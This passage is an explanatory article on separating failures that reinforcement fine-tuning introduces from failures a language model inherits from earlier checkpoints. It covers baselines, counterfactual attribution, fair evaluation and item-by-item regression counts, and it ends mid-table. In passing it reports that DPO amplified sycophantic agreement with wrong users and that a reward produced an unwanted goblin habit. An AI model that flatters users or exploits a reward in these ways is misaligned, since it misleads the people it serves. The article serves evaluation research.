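# Separating failures introduced by reinforcement fine-tuning from failures inherited from the base model

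## What it means for a failure to be inherited or introduced

Developers train a large language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually comes late. The model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose the finished model fails, for instance by siding with a user who is plainly wrong. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have created that failure, made a rare failure common, or left an existing one unchanged. The failure looks the same in all three cases, so an evaluator has to compare the finished model with an earlier one to tell them apart.

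### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces the base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions, so it treats a question as a passage to continue. It also reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxic language, so some failures exist before any fine-tuning begins.

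Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most pipelines. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives safety, politeness and tone as examples of qualities that are hard to teach this way because no single response is correct.

Preference training gets around the difficulty by having annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then train a separate reward model to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Or they can train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

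In the reinforcement-learning (RL) stage the model learns from scores on its own responses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

maximize the average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and R is the score. The second term penalizes drift from a frozen reference model (π_ref), usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training (π) have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is optional. The main training runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set β to zero, so nothing in their objective discourages the model from changing in ways that don't affect the reward.

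The scores can come from a learned judge or from a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses this difference to separate preference tuning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program typically scores a response 1 if the final answer is exactly right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers chose RLVR because every prompt in the model's RL data had an automatic check, so they did not need a reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal.

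The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three open models whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, then RL, followed by DPO and a final alignment stage. The RL-Zero version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to RL.

### Which earlier model?

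Strictly, "base model" means the product of pretraining, but researchers also use it for whatever model their reinforcement learning (RL) started from, which is often a different model. *PEARL* (2026), which trains models to turn word problems into optimization problems, applies the term to both Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL adds reasoning ability beyond the base model. They compared against pretrained models for mathematics but against already fine-tuned models for code, because RL straight from a pretrained model tends to be unstable there. They state this choice openly and it is reasonable, but it gives "beyond the base model" two meanings in one paper. It is safer to keep "base model" for the pretrained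 model and to call the model RL started from the "pre-RL checkpoint".

The choice of baseline checkpoint can change whether a failure counts as inherited or introduced. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave sycophantic agreement at each step after pretraining. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and then held steady through RLVR. The final model therefore inherited its sycophancy if the baseline is the DPO checkpoint, but training amplified it if the baseline is the SFT checkpoint. An evaluator who had only the SFT checkpoint and the final model could easily attribute the increase to reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Using the pretrained model as the baseline might change the answer again. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that a related habit,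 giving up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it, was largely absent from the base models in which researchers could measure it but present after post-training.

These comparisons are all legitimate, but they answer different questions. Similarly, Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that a trial of a drug against a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial of the same drug against an existing treatment. Comparing a model with its pre-RL checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, though the two must also be tested under fair conditions.

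### Attribution as a counterfactual

To attribute a failure to a stage is to make a claim about a model that developers did not ship: how often would the model fail had they left this stage out? Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write the effect of a stage S on the model's behavior for an input x as

γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ stands for the parameters of the finished model, "θ without S" for the parameters it would have ended up with had the updates in S never happened, and γ for any measure of behavior. For present purposes γ is the failure rate.

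When reinforcement learning is the last stage, the pre-RL checkpoint is the counterfactual model, so an evaluator can put the same question to both models as many times as the budget allows. Causal inference rarely allows such a direct comparison. A doctor, for example, can never observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug.

In Apertus 1.5, DPO and final alignment follow RL, so comparing the finished model with the pre-RL checkpoint would mix the effects of all three. Comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after RL isolates its effect at that point, but a later stage may have undone that effect or made it worse. To learn what RL contributed to the finished model, someone would have to rerun the later stages from the pre-RL checkpoint, leaving RL out. Zhang and colleagues retrained small systems this way to check a method that requires less compute and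 estimates the effect from training records. In one test, they divided the training of a comment-toxicity classifier into ten stages and estimated how much each contributed to the model's association of comments with demographic identity terms. Retraining without the three stages that contributed most weakened the association. The method's error bound grows with the number of training steps after the stage, so it is tighter for late stages such as RL, but they leave open whether the method scales to large models.

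The same comparison, applied to a single item (one test question, prompt or task), defines the three verdicts. The item failure rate is the probability that a model fails the item on a fresh sample. A failure is introduced if this rate was zero before the stage and above zero after it. If the rate was already above zero, the failure is amplified if the rate rose and inherited if it did not. A failure that RL reduced but did not eliminate therefore counts as inherited.

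It is hard to establish that a failure rate was zero before fine-tuning. A base model that fails an item 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of producing no failures in 100 samples, so an evaluator who saw none could easily report an amplified failure as an introduced one.

### How much of the failure belongs to the stage

Suppose an evaluator tests each model on the same item 1,000 times. The pre-RL checkpoint fails 20 times and the post-RL model fails 300 times. The item failure rate has risen from 2% to 30%, so the failure is amplified. The excess is 28 percentage points, or 93% (28/30) of the post-RL failure rate.

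The share is worth reporting because the label covers very different situations:

| Failure rate before RL | Failure rate after RL | Label | Excess as a share of later failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | introduced | 100% |
| 2% | 30% | amplified | 93% |
| 28% | 30% | amplified | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | inherited | 0% |

If reinforcement fine-tuning amplifies a failure that had a 2% rate in the base model, the failure is introduced for most practical purposes, but one that started at 28% is mostly inherited.

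The totals do not establish that RL caused 280 of the 300 failures. That figure assumes that RL never prevented a failure, so that the later model failed on every occasion when the earlier model would have. If RL instead fixed all 20 of the earlier model's failures and created 300 new ones, the evaluator would see the same totals, but RL would be responsible for all 300 failures. Even if the figure of 280 is correct, nothing in the 300 responses distinguishes those failures from the 20 that would have happened anyway.

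In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) use totals of this kind to bound the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. If p₀ is the failure rate without the stage and p₁ is the higher rate with it, this probability is at least the excess share, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and at most the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁. For rates of 2% and 30%, the range is 93% to 100%. The excess share is therefore a lower bound, and it is exact only if the stage prevents no failures. Höfler calls it a common fallacy to read the excess share as the probability that exposure caused a particular case.

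With 2% and 30%, the range is narrow and the distinction matters little. It matters far more when an evaluator pools items whose failure rates moved in opposite directions. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, construct an example that applies directly here. If half the items go from a 10% failure rate to 40%, and the other half go from 80% to 10%, the overall rate falls from 45% to 25% and the stage looks like a plain improvement. Yet at least 60% of the remaining failures would not have happened without the stage. The definitions above apply to single items because the average failure rate can fall even when the stage causes most of the remaining failures.

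### Three different claims

"Reinforcement learning caused this failure" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest reading is that one checkpoint differs from another, which can be established with enough samples from both. The jump from 2% to 30% and the doubling of sycophancy in OLMo 3 at DPO are both findings of this kind. They describe particular saved models, so they would stay true even if running the same recipe again produced no such failure.

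A stronger claim is that the training procedure tends to cause the failure. One run cannot establish this, because each run depends on random draws, such as the order of the data and the responses the model happens to sample. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of supervised fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) repeated each training run with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to change an answer when only the framing of the question changes. They also swapped the fine-tuning datasets between two pretrained models. The seeds made some difference, but models that shared a pretrained starting point resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning may be less stable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* reports that whether a model discloses its own failures is unstable under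 RL, and some of its experiments resume training from an identical saved state so that only the later random draws differ.

The most specific claim is that a particular reward caused the failure. Attributing the failure to the RL stage does not establish this, because the stage also contains prompts, an algorithm and perhaps a drift penalty, and it may contain many rewards. OpenAI's description of its own process, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), mentions "reward signals from a variety of sources".

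OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one case to this level, in which the company's models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, and mentions also rose during training in samples without the Nerdy prompt. This is good evidence because the reward favored the behavior and the behavior became more common under it. A second training run, identical except for that reward, would provide stronger evidence, but OpenAI does not describe one.

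The DPO study of sycophancy intervened on the preference data, training 15 models on data from different pairs of teacher models. The sycophancy of the "chosen" teacher relative to the "rejected" one strongly predicted the sycophancy of the student. This supports a claim about the effect of the preference data, which a comparison of released checkpoints could not have supported.

### What to repair

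A failure that the reward created calls for a different reward, but one that came from pretraining may persist however the reward is changed, and the remedy may lie in the pretraining data. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) takes the second approach by looking for the specific capability that a base model lacks when RL almost works, and using the model's failures to select text for further pretraining before RL begins.

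Not everyone can do that. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists the public data behind each stage of several open models, and the pretraining entry is blank for Tülu 3, whose developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1. A team without the pretraining data can only add training afterward. Extra training is also the natural remedy when a stage is missing or when RL never affected the failure. *PEARL* gives an example of a missing stage. When its developers applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B-Base, the model struggled with the required output format and rewards began to decline after about 60 steps. Their other experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning gives such a model a useful start.

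OpenAI needed more than one fix for the goblin habit because it had passed from one model generation to the next. OpenAI found many examples of the creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Comparing that model before and after its own RL stage might therefore have classed the habit as inherited, although it came from a reward in earlier training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

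## Choosing the earlier model and testing it fairly

A model's failure rate on an item depends on how the evaluator scores answers and on elicitation, meaning the prompt, format, examples and sampling settings used to get them. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model in one particular format, which the pre-RL checkpoint may never have seen, so testing both models in that format can misjudge the earlier one.

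If the scoring program cannot read many of the earlier model's answers, a test of ability will usually count them as wrong. The earlier model then looks weaker than it is, and an ability that the later model inherited looks like a result of RL. Misreading can also hide damage done by RL. If the earlier model solved a problem in an unreadable format and the later model gets it wrong, both answers are marked wrong and the failure looks inherited. In a test for a specific bad behavior such as sycophancy, an unreadable answer usually counts as not showing the behavior, so an old failure looks new.

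### The checkpoint

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many published models in one common setup. The scores show how misleading it can be to use a baseline other than the pre-RL checkpoint. Open-RS1, a small model trained with RL, solved 85.1% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and the checkpoint it started from solved 84.9%. DeepSeek had made that checkpoint by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solved 51.7%. Anyone who used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the baseline would credit RL with a 33-point gain that came almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning.

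Comparison with a sibling model can also be misleading. SimpleRL-Zoo, another RL-trained model, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised its score from 64.3% to 76.9%. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 82.9%. The six-point gap matters to someone choosing which model to use, but it does not mean that RL lowered the score by six points, because SimpleRL-Zoo was not trained from the instruction-tuned version.

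### Prompts, limits and tools

A chat template wraps a question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems without a template and 50.6% with the official one. The more general Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 40.0%, while the instruction-tuned versions of both models lost less than two percentage points. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL and found that most of the apparent gain was a return to its original score without the template.

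Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without a template, so dropping it for every model doesn't solve the problem. The pre-RL checkpoint probably needs its template if it has already been instruction-tuned, but probably does better without one if it is a true base model.

Few-shot prompting, which places several solved examples before the question, often helps a base model more than any instruction does. The model continues the pattern in the examples, including where the answer goes and how long it is. The next section describes a study of forgetting that prompts its base models this way.

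Base models also need a stop sequence, which is a string, such as the opening of a new question, at which the software ends generation. Without one, a base model may answer the question, invent another and answer that too. A program that takes the last number as the answer would then grade the wrong problem. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, could not get a usable baseline for Qwen2.5-1.5B because almost all of its outputs ran to the token limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the same base model at 3.3% on MATH-500, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap may well come from outputs that never ended properly.

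The token limit can bias a comparison in either direction. A tight limit cuts off a model that RL has trained to reason at length, and its truncated answers then look like new failures, whereas raising the limit does little to help a base model that rambles. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed published evaluations with limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

The number of attempts has to match as well. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticize papers that give the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and the base model one or a few. Part of the difference is then just extra search. (Sampling the earlier model many times on purpose, to see whether it can ever behave a certain way, is a separate test with its own section below.)

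Access to tools can matter more than any of these settings. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an RL-trained agent's single-attempt success rate on comparison questions was 8.3% without tools and 28.9% with one round of tool use. Further rounds made little difference. An evaluator who gave tools only to the later model could therefore measure an improvement of about 20 points even if the two models were identical.

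### Reading and grading the answer

Evaluation code usually relies on an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the key. Many extractors for mathematics look for a LaTeX command that draws a box around the answer. In Lyu's example, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response by stating that the correct answer is B, while the model trained from it by RL ends with B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

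Lyu scored the same outputs from these two models on 500 multiple-choice science questions with several extractors. RL showed a gain of 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxes, and 9.8 points with one that Lyu wrote to read a stated answer in either place. The gain was 1.0 point with an extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math code, which also picks up option letters elsewhere in the text. With one that looks for a line beginning with "Answer:", RL showed a loss of 1.8 points.

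Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, 82% of the gain measured with public extractors on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared under Lyu's extractor, and 77% disappeared when language models read the responses instead. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt helped only a little, because the RL-trained models still boxed their answers more often.

But on a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu's own extractor also failed on one Llama pair, where RL moved answers to places the extractor doesn't read. The resulting scores showed a loss of 19 points, which an evaluator looking for damage from RL could easily have mistaken for many new failures.

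Evaluators can catch much of this before training. Lyu recommends reporting the share of the base model's outputs in which the extractor finds any answer. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) checked that its base model could often produce coherent answers in the required format, and that the answers were wrong. This starting point is useful because it makes a later improvement harder to explain as a change of format.

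A high extraction rate doesn't guarantee good answers. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a small study with one training run per setting, tested a model that was told to put its answers inside tags. Before training, an extractor that required the tags found only 44 of 140 correct answers. Training that rewarded only the tags raised the model's use of them from 44% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy, measured by the last number in each response, from 22.8% to 2.5%. RL did introduce failures here, but a format score would have shown only improvement.

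When no program can check the answer, the grader is often another language model. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes to such a judge's setup, including the order of the options, can move scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend grading the same outputs under several judge prompts. A judge that scores rambling text lower would also penalize a base model for its style, whatever the content.

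Graders must also decide how to score a model's refusal to answer. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found no answer in 2,492 of the responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and in only 63 from an RL-trained model of the same size. On questions that both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Most of the later model's mistakes therefore look inherited if the grader counts a missing answer as a failure, but many count as new if it accepts "I don't know". RL may not have caused this change, because a model with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and no RL left only 76 questions unanswered. The counts also combine refusals with answers that the extractor could not read, and these should be separate categories.

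### Seven papers with low baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers that reported large gains from RL, some of them with random rewards or no external reward. In most of the papers, the pre-RL model scored well below the figures in official releases or standardized evaluations. In several, the trained model scored below the corrected baseline. They attribute the low baselines to ordinary problems: the wrong format, weak answer parsing, poor sampling temperatures, short token limits and missing few-shot examples.

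The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. Its baseline was about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standardized baseline of 64.3%. Random rewards therefore raised the model to about 70%, which is about 6 points above the standardized baseline. Measured against that baseline, the 16.4-point gain from rewarding format alone nearly disappears.

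*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* gives some details about the other papers in a secondhand summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes. One paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the baseline at 51.7%, which cuts the gain from 38 points to a still substantial 22. Another paper rewarded a model for its own confidence. Once the base model used the usual boxed format on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored higher than the RL-trained model. A third method, Intuitor, did not beat the base model's official few-shot score.

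Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with few-shot scores is somewhat unfair if the trained model was given no examples, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

A reader in the comments disputed the correction for *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that 49% seemed plausible because the developers of Qwen2.5-Math had reported only 55.4% with four examples. The essay's authors replied that the developers had used the full MATH dataset, which is not comparable with MATH-500, and that two other papers had found about 64% on the smaller set.

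The reader's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that the essay had corrected the baselines but not the scores after training, and a better test setup might add 15 points to both. The authors agreed that someone should ideally retest every model in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public. They accepted the narrower conclusion that the papers do not provide enough evidence to be confident in their claims. That seems right, because a low baseline casts doubt on a gain, but measuring how much of the gain remains requires testing both models in the same setup.

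Some gains survived where Hochlehnert and colleagues could run matched tests. SimpleRL-Zoo gained 12.6 points in a single setup, with several runs of each model. But their baseline of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is well below the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues got without a template, so a standardized baseline may not show the best the earlier model can do.

Standardization is still necessary because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift accuracy by as much as 15 points on AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems. Changing the temperature had effects of similar size. The same model's score also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and one model scored 22.2% under one evaluation framework and 17.7% under another. Both checkpoints should therefore run on the same hardware and software.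 Copying the earlier model's score from a paper is risky because a retest could produce a lower or higher score. When Tu and colleagues retested published RL-trained models, one fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while another rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on a different benchmark.

### When the earlier model has seen the test

A baseline can also be misleading because of contamination, which means that the test questions were in the pretraining data. The base model may have memorized an answer but still fail the item because of the prompt or format. If RL teaches the model to handle that prompt or format, recalling the memorized answer looks like a new skill.

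Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each problem, it answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025.

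Wu and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce questions that no model could have memorized. It builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and held back 300 for validation, running separate experiments for 5-step and 10-step problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, although they had raised the same model's score on MATH-500.

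Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorized answer. Their RL algorithm limits how far an update can move each token's probability, here to within 20% of its previous value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, except where these limits apply. A token with a probability of 50% has an upper limit of 60%, and the algorithm pushes it back down if it goes higher. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so the algorithm corrects it only upward, when it falls below its lower limit. As a result, tokens that were already very likely, such as those in a memorized solution, become more likely still.

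The partial-question test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized much of MATH-500. The RandomCalculation result is weaker evidence that memorization explains the success of random rewards, because long calculations are harder for the model as well as new to it. *Mirage or Method?* (2026) finds that many of the surprising RL results appear only when the starting model is already good at the task, which would also predict failure on 10-step arithmetic. Testing on new problems that are easy for the base model would better distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the model largely had the ability before RL, but the original baseline did not show it.

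Contamination also affects how to interpret failures. If the earlier model passed an item by reciting a memorized solution and the later model fails it, RL may have disrupted that memory without harming any general skill. Including newly written items in the comparison helps distinguish lost memorization from lost skill.

### Testing both models in both formats

An evaluator can separate a change of format from a change in behavior by testing both models in both formats. Suppose the failure of interest is agreeing with a user's false claim. The evaluator runs 1,000 items in plain text with a few examples, and again in the chat format from RL training. The following numbers are invented:

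| How often the model agrees with a false claim | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-RL checkpoint | 24% | 6% |
| Post-RL model | 26% | 28% |
| Change after RL | +2 points | +22 points |

Someone who tested only in the chat format would conclude that RL had amplified a rare failure, and that the excess made up 79% (22/28) of the later model's failures. In plain text, the excess is only 8% (2/26), so the failure is almost entirely inherited. The difference between the two changes, 22 − 2 = 20 points, is the interaction between training and format, which measures how much RL's apparent effect depends on the test format.

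The table doesn't show why the earlier model scored 6% in the chat format, so the evaluator has to read the outputs. If 750 of the 1,000 were unreadable and 60 of the other 250 agreed with the false claim, the rate among readable answers is 24%, the same as in plain text. That suggests the checkpoint already had the failure in chat and the grader missed it, though this isn't conclusive, because the readable answers may come from the easier items. If instead all 1,000 were readable and the checkpoint agreed only 60 times, RL extended the failure from plain text to chat, and the failure is mostly new for people who use the model through chat.

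Results from Wu and colleagues can fill in this table with real numbers, using accuracy in place of failures. Without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version solved 83.6%, a gain of 11.4 points. With the template, the scores were 50.6% and 82.2%, a gain of 31.6 points, so the interaction is about 20 points. These gains reflect post-training as a whole, not RL alone.

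A team that can do another training run can also reward only the format. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) did this with the same model, data and algorithm as its main experiment. The format-only model averaged 49.36% on other benchmarks, against 49.39% for the base model, and only the reward for correct answers produced a gain. Format evidently did not explain that gain, although the same kind of reward appeared to add 16.4 points in *Spurious Rewards*.

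### The same prompt or the best prompt?

Using the same prompt for both models can put the earlier model at a disadvantage, because the prompt usually comes from the later model's training. Giving each model the prompt that suits it best removes this disadvantage, but then both the model and the prompt differ, and the evaluator cannot be sure which of them caused a difference in results.

In the invented example, the natural choice is to test the pre-RL checkpoint in plain text and the post-RL model in chat, which gives an increase of 4 points, from 24% to 28%. We can attribute 2 points to training, measured in plain text, and 2 to switching the later model to chat. We can also switch the earlier model to chat first, which lowers the rate by 18 points, and then add 22 points for training. Both calculations total 4 points, and we can't tell from the numbers that either split is the correct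 one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and similar settings separately for each model, while Tu and colleagues recommend using one decoding setup for both. The arithmetic above suggests that the choice should depend on the question being asked.

Testing both models in the format users will have shows how RL changed what users will encounter. Testing the earlier model in the format that lets it show an ability or failure most clearly helps determine whether that ability or failure existed before RL. If the two comparisons lead to the same verdict, the choice of prompt doesn't matter much. If they disagree, the full two-by-two table, with both models tested in both formats, is more informative than either comparison alone.

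A third option is to compare the final model with a checkpoint from early in the RL stage. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features of models during RL and found that formatting changes came first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete within 50 steps. A checkpoint from that point has probably learned the format, so both models can be given the same prompt without putting the checkpoint at much of a disadvantage. But any failure RL introduced in those first 50 steps will look inherited.

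Tuning the prompts tends to favor whichever model gets more attempts. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the earlier model and two on the later one will tend to find that RL did harm. Both models should get the same number of candidate prompts, and the evaluator should choose among them using items excluded from the final comparison.

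## Comparing the two models item by item

To check whether an update has broken anything, programmers run the same tests before and after it and examine every test that used to pass and now fails. This is regression testing, where "regression" means that something got worse. An update can raise the overall pass rate and still break behavior that other software relies on. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue that this risk is why companies rarely replace trained models, even when more accurate ones exist.

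An evaluator can treat reinforcement learning as a model update, give the same items to the pre-RL checkpoint and the post-RL model, and look first at those that only the earlier model passed. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that a neural network, unlike most software, has no separate components to test one at a time. They instead test the model on whole inputs, which they suggest drawing from a task's development set or a collection of critical use cases.

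### The four outcomes

If 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a failure, each item has one of four outcomes. The counts here are invented, for a test of 1,000 items:

| Before → after | Items | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 600 | no failure to explain |
| 0→1 | 120 | RL fixed a failure |
| 1→0 | 100 | RL introduced or amplified a failure |
| 0→0 | 180 | the failure is inherited |

The pass rate rose by only 2 points, from 70% to 72%, but churn, the share of items whose outcome changed in either direction, was 22%. The change in the pass rate reflects only the fixes minus the new failures, so it would have been the same if RL had fixed 20 items and broken none.

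The readings in the table are tentative because each model attempted each item only once. A base model that fails an item 30% of the time will usually pass it, so a 1→0 item may show a failure the base model already had, and some outcomes will differ by chance even if fine-tuning changed nothing. Fine-tuning can also make a failure more frequent on a 0→0 item, for instance by raising the failure rate from 40% to 90%.

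### Negative flips

Yan and colleagues called new failures "negative flips", and most later papers use the term. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. Assuming half of these differences were new failures, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new failures on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

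Starting RL from the earlier model's weights may not preserve everything that model got right. Yan and colleagues trained some classifiers further from their old weights on new data, and these still had negative flips.

Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language tasks in 2021, using BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They report that changing only the random seed produced new failures on up to 3.56% of items. Their tables show higher rates of 4.17% on one task and 11.43% on another, though the second task had only about 300 test items and accuracy on it also fell by 4 points. When they switched to a larger BERT on a task with 40,000 test items, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of items became new failures, about eight times the gain.

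In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied larger models, including Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2. They fine-tuned both on each task before comparing them. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage should continue, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items were new failures. Across their comparisons, new failures tended to be more common when the two models had similar accuracy, so an unchanged average is poor evidence that the models fail on the same items.

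None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but they show that new failures on a few percent of items are normal after almost any retraining. A 3% rate of new failures after RL is therefore not enough to show an effect specific to RL.

### Choosing the denominator

In the invented example, the 100 new failures are 10% of all items, 14% of the 700 items the earlier model passed, and 36% of the 280 items the later model fails. The first percentage estimates how often someone using the later model on similar items would meet a new failure. The second shows how much of the earlier model's performance was lost. The third comes closest to measuring attribution, because it is the share of the later model's failures that are new.

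Some papers report the complements. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two from earlier work. One is the share of items the old model got right that the new model also gets right (86% in the example). The other is the share of items the new model gets wrong that the old model also got wrong (64%).

The choice can reverse a conclusion. The first three rows below come from Echterhoff and colleagues, and the last two follow from them by division:

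| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 72.7% | 24.5% |
| Passed after | 72.9% | 33.1% |
| New failures, of all items | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| New failures, of items passed before | 14% | 35% |
| New failures, of items failed after | 38% | 13% |

As a share of all items, the update introduced slightly more failures on HellaSwag than on GSM8K. But Llama 1 solved only a quarter of the GSM8K word problems, and Llama 2 failed more than a third of those. Even so, most of Llama 2's failures on GSM8K were on problems that Llama 1 had also failed. It is best to report the counts for all four outcomes, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

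Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate for comparing tests of different difficulty. It divides the new-failure rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the earlier pass rate times the later failure rate. In the invented example, the expected rate is 70% × 28% = 19.6%, so the relative rate is about 51%. For two training runs of one small image classifier, they measured 6.4% new failures against an expected 21.1%, a relative rate of about 30%. The two runs tended to fail on the same images even though they started from different weights.

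### What post-training makes models forget

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest item-by-item study of language models, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, and called new failures "forgetting" and fixes "backward transfer". The main text mentions 12 public benchmarks, but the appendix lists 18, which divide into about 100 smaller tests. The benchmarks include MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects), HellaSwag, MATH-500 and recent mathematics competitions.

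Base models received few-shot prompts, and instruction-tuned models received instructions to reason step by step. Each model took every test at least three times. Safety and truthfulness tests appear only in comparisons between two instruction-tuned models, because the solved examples in few-shot prompts would influence the behavior those tests measure.

The table shows some of Harmon and colleagues' overall results. They call forgetting below 10% low, 10–20% moderate and above 20% high. The results are corrected for lucky guesses, and the next part examines that correction.

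| Type of training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B–32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
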